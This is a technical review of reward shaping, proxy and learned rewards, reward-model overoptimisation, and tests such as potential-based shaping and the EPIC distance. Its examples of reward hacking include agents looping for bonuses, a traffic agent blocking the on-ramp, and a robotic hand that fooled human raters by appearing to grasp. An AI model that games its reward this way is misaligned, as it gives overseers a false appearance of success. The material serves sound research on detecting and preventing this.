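# Keeping shaped and learned rewards aligned with the original reward: checks, constraints, ensembles and the evidence for them

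## Original and shaped rewards, and how they come apart

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number for that action in that state. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In a video game, the state is the screen and the actions are joystick moves. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response.

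Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the best policy as the one with the largest expected sum of rewards. Much of the theory discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step. The discounted return of a policy is then the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first step. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fifth step contributes 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

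### Why designers depart from the original reward

The most direct reward is given for completing the task itself, for example 1 for success and 0 for anything else. This is the original reward, or task reward. Designers often cannot train on it alone, most commonly because it is sparse. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on agents that follow written instructions, gives the example of making a cup of coffee. The agent gets no reward until the coffee is ready, but it must first turn on the coffee maker, which may itself be a hard task. The delay adds a second difficulty, because the learning algorithm has to work out which of several hundred earlier actions helped from a single reward at the end.

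The usual remedy is reward shaping, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes as using additional training rewards to guide the agent. Each additional reward is a shaping term, and the shaped reward is the sum of the original reward and its shaping terms.

Sometimes the designer cannot compute the original reward at all, or cannot practically compute it millions of times. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, mention recommender systems, whose engineers may care about users' well-being but can only count clicks and minutes watched. A reward that stands in for another is called a proxy reward. A proxy can also be learned. People compare pairs of outputs, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which output they would prefer. Its score then serves as the reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and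 Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, treat both hand-written and learned rewards as proxies because designers pick them for their correlation with the true reward under ordinary behaviour.

Any of these changes can go wrong in two different ways. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for reaching the loading dock. An engineer adds a bonus for facing the dock, and the robot learns to stand still and face it. Here the shaped reward disagrees with the original reward. Both are written down, so the engineer can prove things about them, or compute both on the same behaviour and compare. Now suppose the robot reaches the dock without its parcel. It still earns the full original reward, although the designer wanted a delivery. Here the original reward disagrees with the intended goal, and comparing the shaped reward with the original won't reveal the problem, since the two may agree perfectly. The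 distinction is a little less clear with a reward model, because people's judgements take the place of a written original reward. Errors can arise both in the model's predictions of those judgements and in people's own judgements of what they want.

### A corridor with a bad bonus

A small example shows how shaped and original rewards can diverge. A corridor has six states, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in state 0 and moves one state left or right at each step (from state 0 it can only go right). Reaching state 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

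An untrained agent that moves at random reaches state 5 after 25 steps on average, which is tolerable. But the average grows with the square of the corridor's length, so in a corridor a hundred steps long it would be 10,000. A designer might therefore add a bonus of 0.2 for each entry into state 2 to encourage progress. Walking straight to the goal now earns 0.656 for the goal and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the bonus, or 0.836 in all. But the agent can also step in and out of state 2 forever. It then receives the bonus on every second step, for a return of 0.18 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.18 / 0.19 = 0.947, which is more than it earns by walking to the goal.

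| Policy | Original reward | Bonus on every entry | Bonus once per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to state 5 | 0.656 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Step in and out of state 2 for ever | 0 | 0.947 | 0.180 |

So the best policy under the shaped reward never finishes the task. A learning algorithm that found the loop would be working correctly, and more training would only make the agent loop more reliably.

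From state 2, walking on is worth γ² = 0.81, and looping with a bonus b is worth γb / (1 − γ²), so looping is worth more when b exceeds γ(1 − γ²), which is 0.171 here. At a discount of 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.020, a fiftieth of the reward for the goal. This is a problem because designers choose discounts close to 1 for long tasks, which are also the tasks where they most want shaping.

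Another way to describe a policy is by its occupancy measure, which is how often, with discounting, it visits each state and takes each action there. In the same example, the looping policy spends about 43% of its discounted time in state 2, and the walking policy spends 8%. Laidlaw and colleagues write a policy's return, up to a constant factor, as the average reward over its occupancy measure. Two policies with similar occupancy measures must therefore have similar returns under any reward with moderate bounds, including one that nobody has written down.

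### Loops in practice

In the best-known historical case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first attempts. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. Klassen reduces this to a row of states in which every step gives a reward of −1, a forward step adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this until it has collected more than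 100, or more than any other finite reward for reaching the goal.

Practitioners have long dealt with this problem by adding rules by hand. Mirchandani and colleagues pay the bonus for each subtask at most once per episode, to rule out cycles. The last column of the table above shows the effect of that rule in the corridor, where the loop's score drops to 0.18 and walking scores higher again. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes a similar rule for an agent that navigates using street-level photographs. The agent has arrived when it comes within 100 metres of the goal, and between 200 and 100 metres it earns a growing fraction of the final reward. It earns this only once per place, and only while it is getting closer. Even so, according to the paper, a longer route could earn slightly more than a shorter one, so the reported results count only the reward at the destination.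 Training on the shaped reward and reporting the original one adds almost no work wherever the original reward is easy to compute, and it would have exposed the corridor loop immediately.

### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan and colleagues tested whether a flawed reward does more damage when the agent is more capable, using four environments. In a traffic simulator, the policy drives a few cars among many that imitate human drivers. In a pandemic simulation with data from Austin, Texas, it tightens, loosens or keeps the current stage of social distancing. In a model of type 1 diabetes, it doses insulin every five minutes. The fourth environment is the Atari game Riverraid. They fixed a true reward for each environment and wrote nine proxies in total, then trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards.

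They sort the proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. An ontologically misspecified proxy uses a different quantity to measure the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

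| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
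| Pandemic | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost missing | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden fall in true reward comes from a highway with an on-ramp, where the proxy was average speed. Policies with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars a little, while those with larger networks kept their car stopped on the ramp. Because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, this raised average speed, but it also raised average commuting time because the stopped car never finished its trip. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, in which an agent past some size adopts a different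 kind of behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A designer who had tested the proxy only on the smaller networks would have missed the problem.

The study also varied capability in ways other than network size. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly level. In the pandemic simulation, more testing, which lets the agent see infections more accurately, slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it.

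Across 30 runs of each policy, these proxies correlated positively with the true reward in nearly every case, before and after training, yet hacking still occurred. Only the proxy that replaced commuting time with speed on the merging road correlated negatively. Checking that the two rewards correlate on typical behaviour therefore doesn't show that they will agree on the less typical behaviour that optimisation can produce.

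I would not rely on the exact counts. Four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew, and in the Riverraid case with the shooting penalty, better agents flew more skilfully and scored more points. The glucose result depends on treating money as the patient's true reward; by the medical measure of risk, the larger networks did better. The samples are also modest, with between 10 and 23 labelled policies for each of the five tasks later used to test an anomaly detector. Sudden failures did occur, though, and no trend in the smaller agents would have predicted them.

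### Measuring the gap when the true reward is human judgement

Pan and colleagues could score every policy on the true reward because they had written it themselves. For a language model, the true reward is what people think of its responses, and asking them at every stage of training costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a model to score the responses. Many later tests of safeguards are based on their design.

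"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward model, treating its score as the truth. The model came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on language models that follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair counted as preferred. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters were trained on 90,000 of these comparisons, with another 10,000 held back for testing. The paper then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

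They optimised the responses in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they left the policy unchanged, generated n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they changed the policy itself. They measured how far each method had gone by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new distribution of responses differs from the old one.

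The gold score rose at first, flattened and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. That last stage is overoptimisation. Two short formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested up to n = 60,000, so the results beyond n = 1,000 tested its predictions. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

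If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, selecting for a high proxy score would make the gold score lag behind, but not fall. The selection would be partly for noise, but if noise and gold score varied equally, half of each gain in the proxy score would still be real. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

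Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This differs from the traffic and pandemic results, where larger networks did more damage. However, the evidence covers only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs could not do.

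*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the ground truth. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these results, although a quadratic in d fits about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the original design to test how much the peak rises with more preference data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, the attainable gain grows no faster than the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, however far the policy moves. Over the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the square root of log M grows by a factor of only 1.4. The measured peaks fit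 the curve closely, but for the smallest proxy a plain log M fits nearly as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The result still needs a test with human preferences, and with actual policy training, since the experiments selected and reweighted responses from a fixed policy.

All gold-model experiments treat the gold score as correct by definition, so they measure how far the proxy departs from the labels it was trained on, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their experiments. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A safeguard that keeps the gold score high would not have prevented this, because the people watching approved of what they saw.

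### Where a safeguard can act

The mechanisms for keeping the rewards in agreement differ mainly in where they step in:

- The form of the reward: the designer uses only shaping terms that provably leave the best policy as it was.
- Before training: the designer compares the two reward functions on the same behaviour and looks for cases they rank differently.
- In the objective: the optimiser has to meet a constraint, such as a minimum return under the original reward.
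- In the scoring: several reward models, or a reward model and a verifier (a program that checks answers by fixed rules), produce the score together.
- During training: a monitor tracks the original reward, or signs of unusual behaviour, and someone stops or corrects the run when they turn bad.

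## Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

The corridor loop pays because the agent collects a bonus whenever it enters state 2 and gives nothing back when it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell removed that profit in 1999 by charging for the exit. In their scheme the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping term

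F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward. Their theorem states that, for any fixed potential, the best policies under the shaped reward are exactly the best policies under the original one. This holds even if the designer's estimates are badly wrong. The method goes by the name of potential-based shaping.

### Why the shaping cancels

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

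[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), which the second subtracts. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The whole sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did afterwards.

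Every policy therefore loses the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if episodes start in random states, this amount is the average potential of the starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that shaping preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best. This matters because training rarely reaches the best policy. If one mediocre policy has a higher expected shaped return than another, it also has a higher expected original return.

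In the corridor, let Φ be 0.2 at state 2 and 0 everywhere else. Entering state 2 adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 0.2. The subtraction is larger because it comes one step later, and discounting reduces it to 0.18, so the two cancel.

| Step | Walk to state 5 | Discounted shaping | Step in and out of state 2 | Discounted shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
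| 2 | 1 to 2 | +0.162 | 1 to 2 | +0.162 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | −0.162 | 2 to 1 | −0.162 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | 0 | 1 to 2 | +0.131 |
| 5 | 4 to 5 | 0 | 2 to 1 | −0.131 |

The shaping terms sum to zero on both routes, however long the loop lasts. Walking to the goal still earns 0.656 and looping earns 0, so the best policy is again the one that finishes the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential form is necessary in a limited sense. If a shaping term doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no best policy under the shaped reward is best under the original. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that relies on the theorem, restates this result. The potential form is therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the environment, but a designer who knows it well may have many others. For example, a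 bonus of 0.1 for every entry into state 2 isn't potential-based, but it does no harm in the corridor, where looping is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds 0.171.

### What a potential does for learning

The potential in the table is safe but of little use, because it draws the agent only as far as state 2. The ideal potential of a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there. In the corridor, it rises from 0.656 at state 0 to 1 at state 4, and is 0 at the goal, where the episode ends. Every step towards the goal then has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every step back has a negative one, so the agent could find its way by looking one step ahead. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) points out that a designer who had this potential would already have solved the task. In practice, designers use guesses, such as the distance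 to the goal.

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping in Q-learning only changes the starting guess, for better or worse. Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the result in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping methods that change during training. Q-learning keeps a table of action values, each an estimate of the return from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. An agent that starts with every value at zero and trains with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose values start at Φ(s). The two tables always differ by Φ(s), so the agents behave alike as long as they choose by comparing the values of actions within a state. The equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks.

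### Potentials over actions and potentials that change

A designer who wants to recommend actions rather than states can define a potential Φ(s, a) over both. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain that the agent must then add Φ(s, a) back to the learned values before comparing them. A potential over states lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays best. With Φ(s, a), each action's value falls by its own potential, which can change their order. In state 2 of the corridor, moving right is worth 0.81 and moving left is worth 0.656. If the designer recommends moving right with a potential of 0.3, the learned values become 0.51 and 0.656, and an agent that picks the larger value wrongly goes left.

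Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may also change during training. The shaping term becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where Φₜ is the potential when the agent leaves state s and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives at s′. The sum still telescopes because each state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived.

To fade a shaping term F out without changing the best policy, the falling weight should go inside the potential. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form: γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s). The natural approach of multiplying F by the weight can change the agent's total reward for visiting a state. Suppose the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 while the agent is in state 2. If the weight multiplies F, the agent receives 0.18 on entering and loses only 0.1 on leaving, a net gain. With Bahrpeyma's form, it receives 0.09 on entering and loses 0.1 on leaving, and these cancel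 after discounting.

### Converting an arbitrary bonus

Most bonuses that designers think of are not differences of potentials. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a general method for converting arbitrary bonuses into this form. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second value function from the bonus and uses it as a changing potential over states and actions. They claimed that the method would not change the best policy.

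Behboudian and colleagues showed, by proof and by experiment, that shaping with a learned potential can change the best policy. The potential depends on the action, so it shifts the values of different actions by different amounts, and the agent has to correct for this when it chooses. According to Bahrpeyma, the correction that restores the guarantee also removed much of the method's benefit in their tests. Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The advice acts directly on the choice of action, with a weight that falls to zero during training. Under the method's stated conditions, bad advice can slow training but does not affect the final result. This guarantee is weaker, because the agent follows the advice to some degree until the weight reaches zero. The earlier method's published guarantee stood for five years before anyone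 corrected it, which is a reason for caution about the literature.

### Exploration bonuses

Many agents earn a bonus, known as intrinsic motivation, for reaching states they have rarely visited or whose outcomes they predict badly. These bonuses shrink as the agent learns, and they are generally not potential-based. An agent may keep seeking novelty when it should be finishing the task. For example, an agent rewarded for prediction errors may keep watching a screen of random noise because the noise remains unpredictable.

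Forbes and colleagues (*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024) convert intrinsic-motivation bonuses into potential-based shaping terms for episodic tasks. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of the bonuses remaining at step t. Their method sets the potential to −Uₜ at every step except the last. The shaping term is then Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, which equals the bonus for that step, so the agent explores as it would with the original bonuses. At the end of an episode of N steps, the potential is −U₀/γᴺ, and the last shaping term cancels the whole discounted sum of bonuses at once.

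This works only if the bonus at each step does not depend on the agent's later actions. A bonus that the agent can no longer change is a constant, so it does not affect which action is best. Suppose instead that an agent earns a bonus for each room it enters exactly once per episode. Entering a room at step 10 and again at step 900 would cancel the bonus from step 10, so the agent would have a reason not to return even if the task required it. Bahrpeyma reads the condition more strictly, as requiring that the discounted total of the bonuses not depend on the agent's actions at all. Novelty bonuses will seldom meet this stricter condition exactly.

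The final deduction also has to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last, which is probably too large for a neural network to learn from usefully. Generalized Reward Matching, a follow-up by the same group, spreads the deductions over several steps. The designer chooses what share of each bonus to deduct at each later step. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and each deduction can take back only bonuses already given. In small grid worlds, agents with uncorrected exploration bonuses settled on worse policies, and the correction prevented this.

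*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes et al., 2025) drops both the restriction to episodes and the condition on later actions. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the original reward and for the bonus. If an action looks worse than the current policy on the original reward, the method cuts its bonus until the action also looks worse in total. If the action looks at least as good, the method raises the bonus where necessary, so that the total is no lower than the policy's own. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare and far apart, this kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while the earlier corrections did no better than training without them. However, unlike the telescoping proof, this guarantee depends on the agent's own estimates and on training settling into a stable policy.

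In 2025, Lidayan and others defined the potential over everything the agent has experienced so far. For example, the potential could be the number of rooms the agent has discovered, which never falls and stops rising once the agent has found them all. According to Bahrpeyma, their result is that if such a potential is bounded and never decreases, then after enough training the policy's return under the original reward comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. This guarantee is approximate and doesn't specify how much training is enough.

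### Neutralised bonuses in ELLA

ELLA, a method by Mirchandani and colleagues, combines a deduction with a limit on the size of the bonus. An agent told to put a red ball next to a blue box, for example, earns a bonus λ (lambda) for completing a simpler instruction on the way, such as going to the red ball. One classifier, trained beforehand on examples, detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction. A second classifier learns during training which simple instructions matter for each task, from what successful episodes have in common.

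If the agent completes the task, the last step subtracts every bonus it has earned, adjusted for discounting, so each successful episode has the same return as under the original reward. In the smallest task, episodes last at most 128 steps and the discount is 0.99, so the adjustment multiplies a bonus by less than 4.

Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Subtracting them there too would preserve the best policy, but a failed episode would then return zero in total, and early in training almost all episodes fail. Instead, Mirchandani and colleagues keep λ so small that no failure can beat a success:

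λ < γᴴ r_H / |G|

Here H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and |G| is the number of simple instructions. The smallest task has 36 simple instructions and a last-moment success earns 2, so λ must stay below about 0.015. By comparison, a quick success earns close to 20. The bound is conservative, and a designer who knows that the task takes less time or involves fewer subtasks can use a larger bonus.

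The proof sketch compares an episode that succeeds with one that fails, so it covers only tasks the agent can be sure of completing. If even the best policy succeeded only once in a hundred attempts, an agent could earn more by collecting bonuses and ignoring the task. The designer would then need a much smaller λ.

The ELLA experiments used BabyAI, a grid world with synthetic instructions, with three runs per method in each of six environments. Agents trained with ELLA learned faster than agents trained without shaping in most environments. ELLA made no difference where the simple instructions were nearly as hard as the task itself, and little difference in an environment with more than a million possible instructions, where the agent seldom saw the same one twice. The bonuses also depended on a good classifier. Two thousand training examples worked as well as 15,000, but with 100 the classifier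 was right only 66% of the time and learning broke down. The ablations varied λ and the two classifiers but not the deduction that neutralises the bonuses, so there is better evidence for the speed-up than for what the deduction contributed.

### Where the guarantee stops

The telescoping sum leaves a term for the final state, and in an episode that ends, discounting does not remove it. Suppose Φ is 2 at state 2 of the corridor and every episode is cut off after ten steps. An agent in state 2 at the cutoff has received the shaping reward for entering and never incurs the penalty for leaving. It keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 2 = 0.697, which is more than the 0.656 for walking to the goal. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent still holds. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement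 Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) restates this condition. If the potential is a trained network, the designer has to impose the zero explicitly, because training does not ensure it.

Learned potentials raise further problems. Adamczyk and others (2025) use the agent's current estimate of a state's value as its potential, so the designer doesn't have to supply any knowledge. Bahrpeyma reports that they proved convergence for agents that store values in a table and measured faster training across the Atari games. But the proof doesn't extend to neural networks, and the shaped reward helps train the estimates used as the potential. When the potential depends on the learner's own parameters, the theorem applies to a larger problem whose state includes those parameters. Bahrpeyma warns that this does not imply that the best policy for the original task is unchanged.

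Replay buffers make a changing potential even harder to handle. Many algorithms store past steps with their rewards and train on them again later. Suppose the potential of state 2 was 0.2 when the agent collected its experience and has since risen to 0.5. If the program updates only the arrival term, entering state 2 now adds 0.45 while leaving it still subtracts 0.2, so the loop again earns extra reward. Storing both original potentials preserves the cancellation along the path the agent took, but each training batch then mixes rewards from many versions of the potential. Recomputing both terms with the current potential gives valid shaping for that moment, but the network's target values shift with every update. Bahrpeyma found no controlled comparison of these options.

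In a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko train a potential on a vision-language model's preferences between trajectories, retrain it periodically and recompute the stored rewards. They cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. Bahrpeyma could not tell from their description whether they recompute both terms or only one, and so lists the guarantee as unconfirmed.

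Reward normalisation can undo the cancellation too. Many training programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. A fixed divisor would be harmless, but if the divisor changes between the entry and the exit, the shaping terms no longer cancel exactly. Over a long run, the changing divisor also alters the weight of the shaping relative to the original reward. Logging the shaping and the original reward separately would at least make this visible.

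Even a flawless implementation preserves only the ranking of policies, so training may still end with a poor one. Laud and DeJong explained in 2003 that shaping can speed up learning by shortening the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and informative feedback. Whether a given potential does this depends on its quality and scale. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that a good potential on too small a scale may make no difference, while one on too large a scale can outweigh the original reward and slow learning. They trained many policies in parallel on the same experience, each with its own potential and scale, and chose each action by a vote among the policies. On two standard benchmarks, this ensemble did at least as well as one whose scales had been tuned.

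In deep reinforcement learning, even changes that the theory treats as irrelevant can matter. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential improved results. At γ = 0.99, lowering the potential of every state by 1, except where the episode ends, gives the agent an extra 0.01 for each ordinary step and 1 for the step that ends the episode. After discounting, these extras total exactly 1 however long the episode lasts, so the order of policies stays the same. But an untrained agent receives quite different rewards from its first few steps. Gupta and others (2023) identified settings in which potential-based shaping substantially harmed performance. In experiments with constrained training, described later, policy-invariant methods performed worse than plain heuristic rewards.

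### Language models

In language-model training, a reward model usually scores a response once, at the end, although the policy chose each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Chan and others proposed in 2024 to divide that final score among the tokens, and proved that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the potential after each token is the part of the score already assigned, and the last token receives the remainder. Every complete response keeps its original total, so the ranking of responses cannot change.

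This preserves the reward model's ranking, including its mistakes. Bahrpeyma argues that the theorem doesn't cover the reward model itself, because it assumes that the original reward is known and correct. The theorem is easier to apply where a verifier marks each answer pass or fail. There, a designer could add credit for intermediate steps in the potential form and know that correct answers still score highest. If a reward model overrates long answers, dividing its score among the tokens would only help the policy learn to write long answers sooner.

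## Tests of agreement between two reward functions

The guarantees for potential-based shaping apply only to shaping terms that have the potential-based form. Many bonuses don't, and a learned reward usually has no separate shaping term to inspect. A designer can instead directly compare the new reward function with the original before training an agent on it.

The more common check is to train a policy on the new reward and score it on the original. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. They object that it requires a full training run and that, if the policy does badly, either the reward or the training may be at fault. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The trained agent goes to A and scores well. If A later becomes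 unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

### Why raw comparison misleads

The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor test of whether they agree. Doubling every reward leaves the order of policies unchanged, yet it changes each reward by as much as its original value. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

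The Pearson correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. It removes part of the problem, because multiplying one set by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves ρ unchanged. But harmless shaping does change ρ. The table compares three shaped rewards with the original reward in the corridor, counting each of the nine possible moves once. The ideal potential is the one described earlier.

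| Added to the original reward | Correlation with the original | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.2 for entering state 2 | 0.96 | Loops for ever |
| Potential of 0.2 at state 2 | 0.93 | Walks to the goal |
| Ideal potential | 0.31 | Walks to the goal |

Raw correlation ranks the rewards backwards, giving the highest score to the bonus that ruins the task and the lowest to the shaping that helps the learner most and leaves the best policy unchanged.

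Ignoring constant offsets can also be a mistake. If the designer adds 0.2 to the reward for every step in the corridor, the new reward's correlation with the original is exactly 1. But the agent can now get 2 by never finishing, compared with about 1.48 for walking to the goal. An offset is harmless only when the agent's choices don't affect how long it keeps receiving it.

### EPIC: removing the shaping first

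Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It involves four steps:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, meaning a collection of transitions (state, action, next state) on which to compare the rewards. Random behaviour in the environment can supply one.
2. Convert each reward to a standard form, in which any potential-based shaping cancels.
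3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over the coverage distribution.
4. Report the distance √((1 − ρ)/2).

The second step replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Suppose a designer has added the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The average reward for leaving s then contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average removes it. The average reward for leaving s′ contains −Φ(s′), and adding γ times that average removes γΦ(s′). The last term cancels the constants left over.

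A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −1 gives a distance of 1. The distance does not change linearly with the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22, and two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart. In the corridor, shaping with either potential leaves the reward at distance 0 from the original. Adding the harmful bonus puts it at about 0.16, if all six states count equally in the averages.

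That 0.16 corresponds to a correlation of 0.95, which many people would accept, although the best policy under the bonus earns none of the original reward. EPIC does come with a theorem about such losses. The regret of a policy is the original return it gives up compared with the best policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that the best policy under reward B has a regret under reward A of at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

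where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ measures the overall size of reward A. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two best policies. If one of them makes a certain move with probability 1 at some step, and that move accounts for one in nine of the sampled transitions, K is at least 9.

The bound shrinks to zero as the EPIC distance D does, so a designer who can make D small enough can guarantee a small loss. For the corridor bonus, D is 0.16 and the bound is more than a hundred times the largest possible loss, 0.656, so it gives no guarantee.

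Measured results were better than the bound suggests. In a simulated maze, Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by four methods, computed their EPIC distances from the true reward, and trained policies on them. They also trained policies in a second maze with the wall moved. The table gives the distances under random coverage and the average true returns over nine runs, where closer to zero is better.

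| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Return, first maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance separated the good rewards from the bad ones in both mazes without any policy training. But there were only four learned rewards, and they fell into two clusters, so this is weak evidence that the distance can make finer distinctions. In the second maze, the preference reward even produced better policies than the true reward.

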